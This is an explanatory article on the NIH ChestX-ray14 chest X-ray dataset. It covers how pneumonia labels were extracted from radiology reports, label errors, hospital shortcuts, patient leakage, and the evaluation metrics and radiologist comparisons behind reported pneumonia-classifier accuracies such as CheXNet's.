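# Label errors, shortcuts and patient leakage in the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, and their effect on the reported accuracy of pneumonia classifiers

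## What is ChestX-ray14, and what does its pneumonia label record?

ChestX-ray14 is a public dataset of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the United States National Institutes of Health. Each image carries labels for up to 14 findings, including pneumonia. Since 2017, researchers have used the dataset to train and test image classifiers, programs that take an X-ray and return a probability for each finding. The accuracy they report for pneumonia depends on the data as well as the program. Some labels are wrong or ambiguous, some images contain clues that correlate with the label without showing disease, and a careless split puts X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

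### Origin and contents

The NIH Clinical Center (2017) announced the dataset's release on 27 September 2017. It is the largest hospital in the United States devoted entirely to clinical research, and its patients volunteer for clinical trials. Many patients in the dataset had advanced lung disease. The hospital wanted researchers anywhere to be able to use the data for free to teach computers to detect disease. It hoped they would develop programs that could notice slow changes over a series of X-rays, and it also hoped to help patients in countries with too few radiologists.

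Wang, Peng and colleagues built the collection from the hospital's picture archive, using images from 1992 to 2015. Their paper, *ChestX-ray8* (2017), is named after the first version, which had 108,948 images and eight labels. Later that year the team added six labels, updated the original eight and renamed the dataset ChestX-ray14. Both names are still used, as in the Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)* (2026).

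The images make up about 60 per cent of all the NIH Clinical Center's frontal chest X-rays, according to the hospital's description, *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*. A separate file gives the labels for each image, along with a patient number, age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, report a mean age of 46.9 years and that 43.5 per cent of the images show female patients. The dataset includes minors. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, counted 1,639 images from minors among the 30,000 they used. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly describe the dataset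 as containing adults only.

The images come from one hospital, but the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, found that they include both intensive-care patients and others. Patients who can stand usually have a PA view, in which the beam passes from back to front. For patients who cannot leave bed, staff often use a portable machine to take an AP view, in which the beam passes from front to back. Shih and colleagues' 30,000 images included 16,248 PA and 13,752 AP views. *Benchmarking MedViT and hybrid CNN–ViT architectures for multi-label thoracic disease classification*, published in April 2026, wrongly describes the whole dataset as AP.

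The public images are much less detailed than the ones the hospital's radiologists read. The originals measured about 3000 by 2000 pixels with 3,000 to 4,000 grey levels, while the released files have 1024 by 1024 pixels and 255 grey levels. Oakden-Rayner puts the loss of complexity at around 99 per cent, which matches the result of multiplying pixels by grey levels. Measured in bits, at roughly 12 per pixel before and 8 after, the loss is nearer 88 per cent. Developers often shrink the images further. *CheXNet* (2017), the Stanford paper that presented a pneumonia classifier as equal to radiologists, reduced them to 224 by 224 pixels, about a twentieth of the pixels in the public files. These reductions can remove faint or small signs of disease.

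### From the written report to the label

Wang and colleagues used software to extract the labels from the reports that radiologists had written for each X-ray during ordinary care. These are report-derived labels, as opposed to image-derived labels, which a radiologist assigns by examining the image for that purpose.

The team first listed eight common findings with advice from radiologists, then searched the archive for reports related to those words. Software kept each report's "Findings" and "Impression" sections, where radiologists describe the image and sum it up, and left out the section giving the reason for the X-ray. If a report had neither section, the software used all of it. Two programs, DNorm and MetaMap, searched the remaining text for disease words and matched each one to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. The entries for pneumonia range from the plain word to "left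 lower zone pneumonia" and "recurrent aspiration pneumonia". The team merged the two programs' results to miss as few mentions as possible.

Radiologists spend much of a report ruling diseases out, so a mention of a disease is weak evidence by itself that the patient has it. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple search for "clear of" followed by a disease would mark only the first disease as absent and count the other two as positive findings. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each sentence through a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, and wrote rules that apply to the resulting diagram. In the diagram of this phrase, "clear" connects to all three diseases, so one rule marks them all as absent.

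The rules also discard a disease that follows an uncertain phrase such as "may represent", "cannot exclude" or "concern for", just as they do after "no". Each remaining finding becomes a label on the image, so one image can have several. If none of the 14 findings remains, the image is labeled "No Finding", which doesn't mean the patient is healthy. For example, the image of a patient with a broken rib and clear lungs would get this label.

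An invented report shows what this does to pneumonia. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and the radiologist writes:

> Indication: fever, cough, rule out pneumonia.
> Findings: New patchy infiltrate in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax.
> Impression: Right lower lobe infiltrate, which raises concern for pneumonia.

The software skips the first line, so the word "pneumonia" there has no effect. In the other two lines it finds infiltrate, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and pneumonia. It discards effusion and pneumothorax because of the word "no", and pneumonia because of "concern for". The image's only label is therefore Infiltration. The patient's doctor may well have prescribed antibiotics, but the dataset treats the image as negative for pneumonia. If a less cautious radiologist had written "right lower lobe pneumonia" for the same image, the label would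 be positive.

A positive pneumonia label records that a radiologist named the disease in the report without hedging. A negative label is less specific because it covers patients with clear lungs, patients whose radiologist described a shadow without naming its cause, and patients whose radiologist suspected pneumonia but hedged. Rafferty and Rajan point out that CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, keeps uncertain findings in a separate category, while ChestX-ray14 often forces them into yes or no.

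Outsiders cannot check these decisions because the NIH never published the full set of reports. In its description of the dataset, the NIH estimates that the software is over 90 per cent accurate. That figure measures how well the software processed the text, not how often a label fits the image. The closest available check is a set of eight sample reports that Wang and colleagues printed, with their labels, to illustrate another part of their work. Three of the eight appear to be mislabelled. In one, the radiologist described lungs "clear without infiltrate or effusion", but the image is labelled Infiltration. In another, the radiologist noted that effusions were decreasing, but the label Effusion is missing. The third is labelled Pneumonia, although the printed text describes infiltrates and consolidation and does not contain the word "pneumonia". Eight reports chosen for a different purpose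 cannot give an error rate, but they show the kinds of error to expect.

This kind of disagreement between the recorded label and the true state of the image or patient is called label noise. Rafferty and Rajan give an example for pneumonia from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset whose reports are available to researchers. A patient with a history of lymphoma had come in with a fever, and the radiologist concluded: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The labelling software, which was not the program used at the NIH, marked the image positive for pneumonia.

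A radiologist drew boxes around the diseased area in 983 of the NIH images. These boxes do not test whether the labels are correct, because the radiologist received the name of the disease with each image and only had to show where it was.

### Pneumonia, infiltration and consolidation

Three of the 14 labels, pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, overlap in meaning. Consolidation describes the appearance of an evenly dense patch of lung that hides the edges of the vessels and airway walls, usually because something other than air fills the space. Infiltration is a looser word for shadowing in the lung. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) lists it as a deprecated term that may mean consolidation, fibrosis, collapsed lung tissue or fluid, depending on the writer. The Fleischner Society, a body of chest-imaging specialists whose glossary many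 radiologists follow, advises against using it.

Pneumonia is a lung infection, and consolidation is one way it can appear on an X-ray. Shih and colleagues explain that oedema (fluid in the lung) can also appear as consolidation and look like pneumonia. Bleeding into the lung can look the same. To tell these conditions apart, a doctor needs the patient's history, temperature and other vital signs, and blood tests. After reviewing the images, Oakden-Rayner concluded that radiologists can rarely distinguish pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration without clinical information, and so did not try to re-sort the images into those three classes.

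The labels are separate because radiologists at the NIH used all three terms in their reports, sometimes for the same shadow, and the software recorded whichever it found. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" may be relying on a fever mentioned in the request form as much as on the image. A classifier that receives only the image lacks that information, so part of what distinguishes a pneumonia label from an infiltration label may be impossible for any model to recover from the pixels.

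Several later teams merged the classes. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* groups pneumonia, consolidation and infiltrate as "lung opacity". Shih and colleagues took 15,000 images with any of the three labels for the RSNA pneumonia set, a relabelled part of ChestX-ray14 made for a 2018 competition. They asked radiologists to mark any opacity that would suggest pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever, which can be judged from the image.

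The counts differ between releases, which explains some of the conflicting figures in the literature. The first two columns below give the counts Wang and colleagues published. The last column gives the counts from the later label file, which appear in *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) and in *NIH Chest X ray dataset*, a copy on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face.

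| | First version, 8 labels | ChestX-ray14, 2017 | ChestX-ray14, later label file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 108,948 | 112,120 | 112,120 |
| Pneumonia | 1,062 (1.0%) | 1,353 (1.2%) | 1,431 (1.3%) |
| Infiltration | 10,317 (9.5%) | 19,871 (17.7%) | 19,894 (17.7%) |
| Consolidation | no such label | 4,667 (4.2%) | 4,667 (4.2%) |
| Normal or No Finding | 84,312 (77.4%) | 60,412 (53.9%) | 60,361 (53.8%) |

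Between the first and second versions of the dataset, the number of images grew by 3 per cent, but the number labelled Infiltration almost doubled. This is probably because the team updated its text processing. If so, thousands of these labels depended on the software version.

Of the 1,353 images labelled Pneumonia in 2017, 1,046 had at least one other label. Some researchers keep only the images with no second label, which is apparently how *Evaluating the impact of view position in X-ray imaging* arrives at 322 pneumonia images. *CheXNet* instead counted every image with the pneumonia label as positive and all others as negative. The negatives therefore included all the images labelled Infiltration or Consolidation but not Pneumonia. Infiltration labels outnumber pneumonia labels about 14 to one, so a classifier trained this way has to learn a distinction that radiologists say they can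 rarely make from the image.

### Training, testing and scoring a classifier

Most of the classifiers tested on ChestX-ray14 are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine those responses to detect larger shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each label. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes how much each patch should influence every other, so even its first layer can combine information from distant parts of the chest.

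Developers usually build either kind by taking a network already trained to sort millions of everyday photographs and continuing its training on X-rays, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning saves time and helps when there are few examples, as there are for pneumonia.

Researchers divide the images into training data, used to adjust the network's internal numbers, validation data, used to choose settings, and test data, held back for the final score. An internal test uses new images from the hospital that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from another hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that internal scores may lead doctors to overestimate how well a system will work at other hospitals.

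The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random positive image than to a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score of positive > score of negative) + ½ P(scores equal)

Suppose a classifier gives two pneumonia images scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three other images scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a pneumonia image with one of the others, and the pneumonia image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The labels determine which images count as pneumonia, so a classifier that ranks the patients correctly gets a lower AUROC when labels are wrong.

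The AUROC does not show how often an alarm would be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of the cases called positive that are truly positive. It depends on prevalence, the share of positives in the data:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier detects, and specificity is the share of negatives that it correctly classifies as negative. If both are 80 per cent, then in 10,000 images with ChestX-ray14's pneumonia prevalence of 1.3 per cent, the classifier detects 104 of 130 pneumonias and wrongly flags 1,974 other images. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that are true cases, is therefore 5 per cent. Zech and colleagues also used data from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label.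 The same classifier would have a positive predictive value of about 68 per cent there. For labels, positive predictive value is the share of images labelled "pneumonia" in which a radiologist agrees.

The gap between those two hospitals also gives an example of a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, a network could identify an image's hospital almost without error. It could then improve its results by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher pneumonia score, regardless of the state of the lungs. This would not help at a third hospital.

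Patient leakage occurs when images of the same patient appear in both the training and test data. For example, a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray on Monday and another on Tuesday. If a researcher splits the images at random, one may end up in the training data and the other in the test data. Both show the same ribs and scars, and very likely have the same label, so the network can label the test image correctly by matching it to the training image. A patient-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the data. The official split that the NIH published with ChestX-ray14 is patient-disjoint, with 86,524 images for training and validation and 25,596 for testing.

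## How accurate are pneumonia classifiers said to be, and why do the figures differ so much?

*RepViT-CXR* (Ahmed, 2025) reports an accuracy of 98.95 per cent for a vision transformer fine-tuned to detect pneumonia. *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification* (Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.713 for pneumonia, also for a fine-tuned vision transformer.

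Most of the gap comes from differences in the data and the measure. Ahmed used the Guangzhou paediatric set, a separate collection of 5,856 children's X-rays. About 73 per cent of them show pneumonia and the rest are normal. He counted how many the network classified correctly. Strick and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, where 1.3 per cent of the images carry the pneumonia label and many of the others show another disease. They measured how well the network ranked the images. Changing the dataset, the measure or the test images can move a score by tens of points even when the classifier stays the same.

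### Accuracy, precision and F1 when pneumonia is rare

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. In the 2017 release of ChestX-ray14, 1,353 of the 112,120 images have the pneumonia label. A program that labels every image "no pneumonia" is right about the other 110,767, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent.

In a set of 10,000 images with a prevalence of 1.2 per cent, 120 have the pneumonia label and 9,880 do not. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 70 per cent would flag 84 of the 120 and raise 2,964 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be 84 / 3,048, or about 3 per cent, so roughly one in 36 flagged images would have the label. Its accuracy would be 70 per cent, 29 points lower than that of a program that labels every image negative.

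These are realistic numbers for ChestX-ray14. If the classifier's scores for positive and negative images form two bell curves of equal width, 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of 0.77, which is almost exactly what the CheXNet team reported for pneumonia. The same assumption gives the results of a stricter threshold, meaning that the classifier flags only the images with higher scores:

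| Sensitivity | Pneumonias found, of 120 | False alarms | Positive predictive value | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84 | 2,964 | 2.8% | 0.05 | 70.0% |
| 30% | 36 | 571 | 5.9% | 0.10 | 93.4% |
| 10% | 12 | 98 | 10.9% | 0.10 | 97.9% |
| 0% (flags nothing) | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 98.8% |

Accuracy rises down the table as the classifier misses more and more patients.

Machine-learning papers usually call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. That area is about 0.055 for the classifier in the table, while a classifier that guesses at random gets an area equal to the prevalence, here 0.012. The same classifier can therefore have an AUROC of 0.77 and a precision-recall area of 0.055 on the same images.

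F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pneumonias found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of pneumonias missed. At 70 per cent sensitivity, F1 in this example is 168 / 3,168, or 0.05. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and sensitivity, so a precision of 3 per cent keeps it low however many pneumonias the classifier finds. No threshold in this example raises F1 much above 0.11.

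Strick and colleagues got similar F1 scores for pneumonia: 0.082 with their strongest network, a CNN, and zero with their vision transformer. The zero means that no image labeled with pneumonia scored above the threshold. For the transformer, they had set the threshold at a probability of 0.5 for every finding, which they thought was probably too high, while for the CNN they chose a separate threshold for each finding. A network trained on a label present in one image out of 80 learns to give small probabilities, so it can rank the images moderately well and still never reach 0.5.

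Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, explain why AUROC and F1 respond differently to prevalence. AUROC compares positive images with negative ones, so doubling the number of negatives of the same kind leaves it unchanged. F1 counts false alarms, which double with the negatives, so it falls. A program that calls every image pneumonia gets an F1 of 0.02 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.84 on the Guangzhou set, where pneumonia is much more common.

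None of these measures reflects how harmful each kind of error is. Rafferty and Rajan point out that a missed pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one.

### The choice of images

The AUROC does not depend on how many negatives a test has, but it does depend on what they show. It is a weighted average over the kinds of negative image:

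AUROC = (share of clear lungs × AUROC against clear lungs) + (share of other disease × AUROC against other disease)

In ChestX-ray14, about 55 per cent of the images without the pneumonia label have no finding at all, and 45 per cent have another finding. If a classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 against the images with no finding and 0.62 against the others (both figures are invented), its overall AUROC would be 0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.62, or 0.76. A researcher who left out the images with another finding would report 0.88 for the same classifier. The Guangzhou set has only pneumonia and normal images, so every test on it is of this easier kind.

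Shih and colleagues built the RSNA pneumonia set from 15,000 ChestX-ray14 images labelled pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation, 7,500 labelled "No Finding" and 7,500 with some other finding. The first three labels therefore cover half of the set, compared with at most 23 per cent of the full dataset. After relabelling, the set has more positives than the full dataset, its labels come from the images, and its definition of a positive is broader than the word "pneumonia" in a report. Accuracy, precision and F1 on this set are therefore not comparable with figures for the whole of ChestX-ray14.

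Researchers also select images within ChestX-ray14. Rafferty and Rajan, for instance, used only PA views and six labels, and removed some images from the more common classes to balance the data. They had a good reason to drop the AP views, since they wanted to compare hospitals without the view affecting the result. But such choices mean that two papers can both report results on ChestX-ray14 after testing on very different images.

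### The Guangzhou paediatric set

The X-rays in this set come from children aged one to five at the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. Daniel Kermany and colleagues published the set in 2018. According to *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021), it is called the "Kermany dataset", the "Paul Mooney dataset" (after the person who put it on the data-science site Kaggle) and the "Kaggle dataset". ChestX-ray14 is also on Kaggle, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

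The original release had 5,232 training images (2,538 of bacterial pneumonia, 1,345 of viral pneumonia and 1,349 normal) and 624 test images (390 of pneumonia and 234 normal). Two doctors labelled all the images, and a third checked the test labels. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* notes that outsiders don't know which clinical criteria, if any, the doctors used besides the image.

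Most people download the Kaggle copy, which sets aside just 16 images for validation, according to *Chest X-Ray Images Pneumonia*, a University of Central Florida catalogue entry. A single error therefore changes the validation accuracy by more than six percentage points, so the set is too small to help in choosing settings. Developers tend to choose them on the test images instead, or to divide the data again.

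Several vision transformers trained on these X-rays are available on Hugging Face. One, *vit-finetuned-chest-xray-pneumonia*, has a stated accuracy of 95.51 per cent. Its training log is enough to work out which folders of images were used. Each pass through the training data took 326 steps of 16 images, or 5,216 images, which is the size of the Kaggle training folder. Every accuracy in the log is a whole number of images divided by 624, the size of the test folder, and 95.51 per cent is 596 correct out of 624.

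The developer measured accuracy on those images after each of ten passes, and it ranged from 90.71 to 95.83 per cent. The published figure comes from the fifth pass, which had the lowest loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the same images. The test images were therefore used to choose the model as well as to test it, which tends to inflate its measured accuracy. Another developer later retrained the same starting network on the same data and described the result in Hugging Face's *ViT Fine-Tuned for Chest X-Ray Pneumonia Detection*. The retrained model got 91.99 per cent, against 95.35 per cent for the original in the same comparison, a difference of 21 out of 624 images. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.984 and 0.992, so part of the accuracy gap may come from the classification threshold.

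A second popular model, *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification* on Hugging Face, has a stated accuracy of 97.42 per cent. Its developer used 5,824 normal and pneumonia X-rays, apparently a re-divided copy of the Guangzhou set. Hugging Face lists 4,077 of them for training, 1,165 for validation and 582 for testing. The stated accuracy is based on the validation images, of which the model classified 1,135 correctly, but the developer had also used those images to decide when to stop training.

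Ahmed made a similar choice. He divided the images 80 to 20, stopped training when accuracy on the 20 per cent stopped improving, and kept the version that scored best there. He lists seven earlier results on the Guangzhou set, with accuracies from 84.5 to 98.0 per cent. The earlier researchers held back between 8 and 23 per cent of the images, and one used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test. The ranking therefore depends partly on which images each researcher used for testing.

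A repackaged version, PneumoniaMNIST, avoids some of these problems. It keeps the original 624 test images and sets aside 524 of the training images for validation. Each child's images all stay in the same split, according to *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*.

An accuracy of 95 per cent or more on this set measures how often a model agrees with the Guangzhou doctors about whether a young child's X-ray shows pneumonia or is normal. A model that called every test image pneumonia would score 62.5 per cent. The 95 per cent figure does not measure how well a model does with adults, or whether it can tell pneumonia from fluid, collapsed lung or a tumour, because the set has no such images. No one can convert it into an expected score on ChestX-ray14 either.

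### CheXNet and the radiologists

The best-known claim about ChestX-ray14 came in November 2017, seven weeks after the NIH released the data, when a Stanford group announced that *CheXNet* could detect pneumonia better than practising radiologists. The network is a DenseNet-121, a CNN with 121 layers. A DenseNet groups its layers into blocks, and each layer receives the output of every earlier layer in its block, not just the one before it as in a simple CNN. This makes a very deep network easier to train.

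The team started from a network trained on photographs and replaced its last layer with one that produces a single number, the probability of pneumonia. To stop the network from simply learning to answer "no", they weighted the errors in training:

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for an image labeled with pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and p is the network's predicted probability of pneumonia. The weight w₊ is the share of negative images in the training data, and w₋ is the share of positive images. With ChestX-ray14's proportions, an error on a positive image counts about 82 times as much as an equal error on a negative one.

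To compare the classifier with doctors, the team set aside 420 images from 389 patients as a test set. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, independently labelled each image for all 14 findings, without any information about the patients. One of the four specialised in chest imaging. No patient in the test set appeared in the training data, a rule the team adopted after an earlier version of the paper had used a different split.

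The team chose the 420 images so that each of the 14 labels appeared at least 50 times, rather than at random, according to *Will the computer see you now?*, Gichoya and Borstelmann's account of a radiologists' journal club that discussed the paper in January 2018 with most of its authors present. At least 12 per cent of the images had the pneumonia label, about ten times the share in the full dataset. The test patients also seem to have had unusually many X-rays. The three parts of the data together include all 30,805 patients but leave out 6,712 images. If those are the test patients' other X-rays, the 389 test patients had about 18 images each on average, compared with fewer than four across the dataset.

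No independent record showed who had pneumonia, so the radiologists' readings served as the reference. In the final version of the paper, the team scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet against all four. CheXNet had an F1 of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

Earlier versions of the paper used the AUROC. The first gave 0.788 on the 420 images, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?* reported at the time, and a revision gave 0.828. Gichoya and Borstelmann write that the scoring was unfair to the radiologists until the last revision, and that Oakden-Rayner, who had examined the paper independently, praised the Stanford team for correcting it.

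The radiologists' average of only 0.387 means that the four experts often disagreed about which images showed pneumonia, which is a reason for caution. The chest specialist scored 0.442, slightly higher than CheXNet. The result supports the claim that CheXNet agreed with the panel a little more than the average radiologist on it did, which is much weaker than the claim that CheXNet was better than radiologists.

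The choice of test images also affects the F1, because it sets the prevalence of pneumonia. A classifier with 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity would get an F1 of 0.36 on 420 images, 50 of them showing pneumonia, but 0.05 on the full dataset. Prevalence alone could therefore explain most of the gap between CheXNet's 0.435 and the 0.082 that Strick and colleagues reported eight years later. Strick and colleagues could not repeat the original comparison, because the Stanford group did not release the radiologists' labels.

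Many doctors objected to the task because an X-ray alone cannot settle whether a patient has pneumonia. Gichoya and Borstelmann give the example of a patient with a weak immune system, whose X-ray may show no sign of pneumonia because the body cannot respond to the infection. The Stanford team acknowledged that neither the network nor the radiologists had the patient's history, earlier X-rays or a side view, and that up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses need the side view. Radiologists normally use all of these, so working without them is a greater disadvantage to radiologists than to a network that never had them.

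Stanford's news story, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), claimed more than the paper did. It described a system able to "diagnose pneumonia better than expert radiologists working alone". According to the magazine Practical Patient Care, Oakden-Rayner did not blame the Stanford team for the confusion between detecting signs on an image and diagnosing a disease, because the team had been careful with its terms.

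Fytas and colleagues raise a more general doubt about claims that a network beats radiologists. Labels taken from reports draw on what the doctor knew about the patient, while labels made from the images usually do not. A network may therefore seem better because it follows one of these conventions more closely than the doctors in the comparison did, rather than because it recognises disease better.

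The Stanford group's larger follow-up, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), tested a successor called CheXNeXt on 420 ChestX-ray14 images, again with at least 50 for each label. This time three chest specialists set the reference by majority vote, and the study compared the network with nine other readers, six of them qualified radiologists and three trainees.

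For pneumonia, CheXNeXt had an AUROC of 0.851 and the radiologists had 0.823. The difference of 0.028 was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.087 to 0.125). Across all 14 findings, the network did better than the radiologists on one, worse on three, and not significantly differently on ten. The radiologists gave only yes-or-no answers, which do not produce an AUROC directly, so the team fitted a curve to their results and acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. The team described CheXNeXt's performance as "comparable to" that of radiologists, a more modest claim than the one made for CheXNet.

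### Scores on ChestX-ray14 itself

The Stanford group also tested CheXNet against ChestX-ray14's own report-derived labels, as most later researchers have done with their models. They trained a version that predicts all 14 findings and split the patients at random, with 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. This version's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.768, compared with 0.633 for Wang and colleagues' original network. The 0.768 is lower than the 0.828 from the radiologist comparison, but the networks, images and labels all differed, so nobody can attribute the gap to any one of them.

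In 2025, Strick and colleagues tried to reproduce CheXNet and then improve on it, using their own patient-disjoint split instead of the official one. They trained a copy of CheXNet, a vision transformer, and DACNet, which is a DenseNet-121 like CheXNet but uses a loss that gives more weight to images that are hard to classify. The table lists their pneumonia scores separately from the averages that papers usually report in the abstract.

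| Network | Pneumonia AUROC | Mean AUROC, 14 labels | Pneumonia's rank among the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CheXNet*, 2017 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 13th |
| Strick and colleagues' copy of CheXNet | 0.656 | 0.793 | 13th |
| Strick and colleagues' vision transformer | 0.713 | 0.794 | 12th |
| Strick and colleagues' DACNet | 0.740 | 0.853 | 13th |

The copy of CheXNet scored 0.11 lower on pneumonia than the original, although the researchers followed the published method as closely as they could. Some of that gap must come from the different data split and from details of training. If a paper's new network scores only a few hundredths higher than its own copy of an older network, it may therefore not be better than the original.

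DACNet has a higher average AUROC than CheXNet but a lower pneumonia score, so a higher average does not guarantee better accuracy on pneumonia. About half of the gain in the average comes from hernia, whose AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.997. Hernia counts as much in the average as any other label, but it is the rarest of the 14, so a test set has few examples of it and its AUROC can vary widely with the choice of test patients.

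Pneumonia consistently scores near the bottom of the 14 findings. Only infiltration scored lower in CheXNet and DACNet, and only infiltration and nodule scored lower for the vision transformer. A shortage of examples cannot fully explain this, because infiltration is the most common finding and hernia, which is rare, is among the easiest to classify. The overlap in meaning between pneumonia, infiltration and consolidation is a likelier cause.

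In the CheXNeXt study, chest specialists supplied the labels, and the network's score for pneumonia tied for eighth among the 14 findings. The human readers' score for pneumonia ranked eleventh, so it was still one of the harder findings for doctors. The change of labels may have helped the network, but the network and the test images had also changed.

The labels can also change which model appears to be best. Fytas and colleagues compared CNNs with several chest X-ray foundation models, which learn from many X-rays and their reports before being adapted to a particular task. They scored the models on X-rays from Cambridge, England, and from Boston, against both report-derived and image-derived labels. For some findings, the model that came first with one set of labels did badly with the other. A ranking based on ChestX-ray14's labels may therefore differ from one based on labels that radiologists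 assign by looking at the images.

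## How often is the pneumonia label wrong?

The most direct check of the pneumonia label covers 50 images. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) judged that 30 of them could plausibly show pneumonia, or 25 by a stricter standard. Groups of radiologists relabelled thousands of ChestX-ray14 images in two larger projects, one for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and one at Google, but neither project was designed to measure the accuracy of the original pneumonia label.

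An image may have the pneumonia label without showing pneumonia, or show pneumonia without having the label. The evidence on the first kind of error is rough, and there is very little evidence on the second.

### One radiologist, 50 images per label

Oakden-Rayner first browsed about 100 random images from each class to learn what was typically wrong with the labels. He then drew a separate random sample of 50 images per class and checked each image only for the finding on its label, so he did not check images labelled pneumonia for the other 13 findings.

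The dataset's documentation does not define the labels, so he applied two rules of his own. Under the first, permissive rule, a label was correct if the image could plausibly show the finding. A hazy shadow at the base of the lung could pass as consolidation or as fluid around the lung, but not as a mass. The second rule was closer to what a radiologist would normally report. The table gives the positive predictive value of four labels under each rule, next to the figure Wang and colleagues published for their software.

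| Label | Permissive rule | Stricter rule | Wang and colleagues, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | not tested |
| Normal (No Finding) | 76% | 62% | 87% |

Moving to the stricter rule removed 5 of the 50 pneumonia images and 15 of the 50 infiltration images. The drop was probably larger for infiltration because the word has a loose meaning. Oakden-Rayner also looked for a pattern that would explain why one image was labeled pneumonia and a similar one infiltration or consolidation. He found none, and suggested that the differences may be mostly arbitrary.

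The 66 per cent in the last column comes from a test that Wang and colleagues ran on Open-i, another public collection of chest X-rays, with about 4,000 reports that people had labelled by hand. The test shows how well their software processed text from a different source, and it involved no images from ChestX-ray14. A third of the software's pneumonia labels in that test were wrong. The NIH's estimate that the labels are over 90 per cent accurate can still be true, because accuracy also counts the many reports that the software correctly left without a label.

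With a sample of fifty images, a measured value of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent, and a measured value of 50 per cent has one of about 37 to 63 per cent. The sample is therefore too small to show whether pneumonia labels are more or less reliable than infiltration labels under the permissive rule.

Oakden-Rayner also worked from poorer images than the NIH radiologists had seen. The public files have so few grey levels that the heart often appeared pure white, and he regularly could not see any disease behind it. An NIH radiologist could have seen pneumonia there on the original and reported it correctly. Such cases make the labels look less accurate than they are. The permissive rule has the opposite effect, because it counts doubtful labels as correct.

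### Pneumonias without the label

Oakden-Rayner looked for pneumonia only in images that already had the label, so this design cannot be used to count any cases missed among the other 110,689 images.

If 1 per cent of the images without the pneumonia label show pneumonia, the label missed about 1,107 cases. That is more than the 859 correct positive labels that remain if 60 per cent of the 1,431 are right, and the label would have caught only 44 per cent of the visible pneumonias. A random sample of 50 images without the label would contain half a case on average, too few to estimate the rate. To measure a rate of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, a radiologist would have to read about 1,500 images and decide whether each shadow was pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation, which Oakden-Rayner had declined to do.

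Of the 50 "normal" images in his sample, between 12 and 19 showed some abnormality, depending on the rule. If the same proportion held for all 60,361 images labelled No Finding, roughly 14,500 to 23,000 would show an abnormality. His figures do not include how many of the abnormalities in the sample looked like pneumonia.

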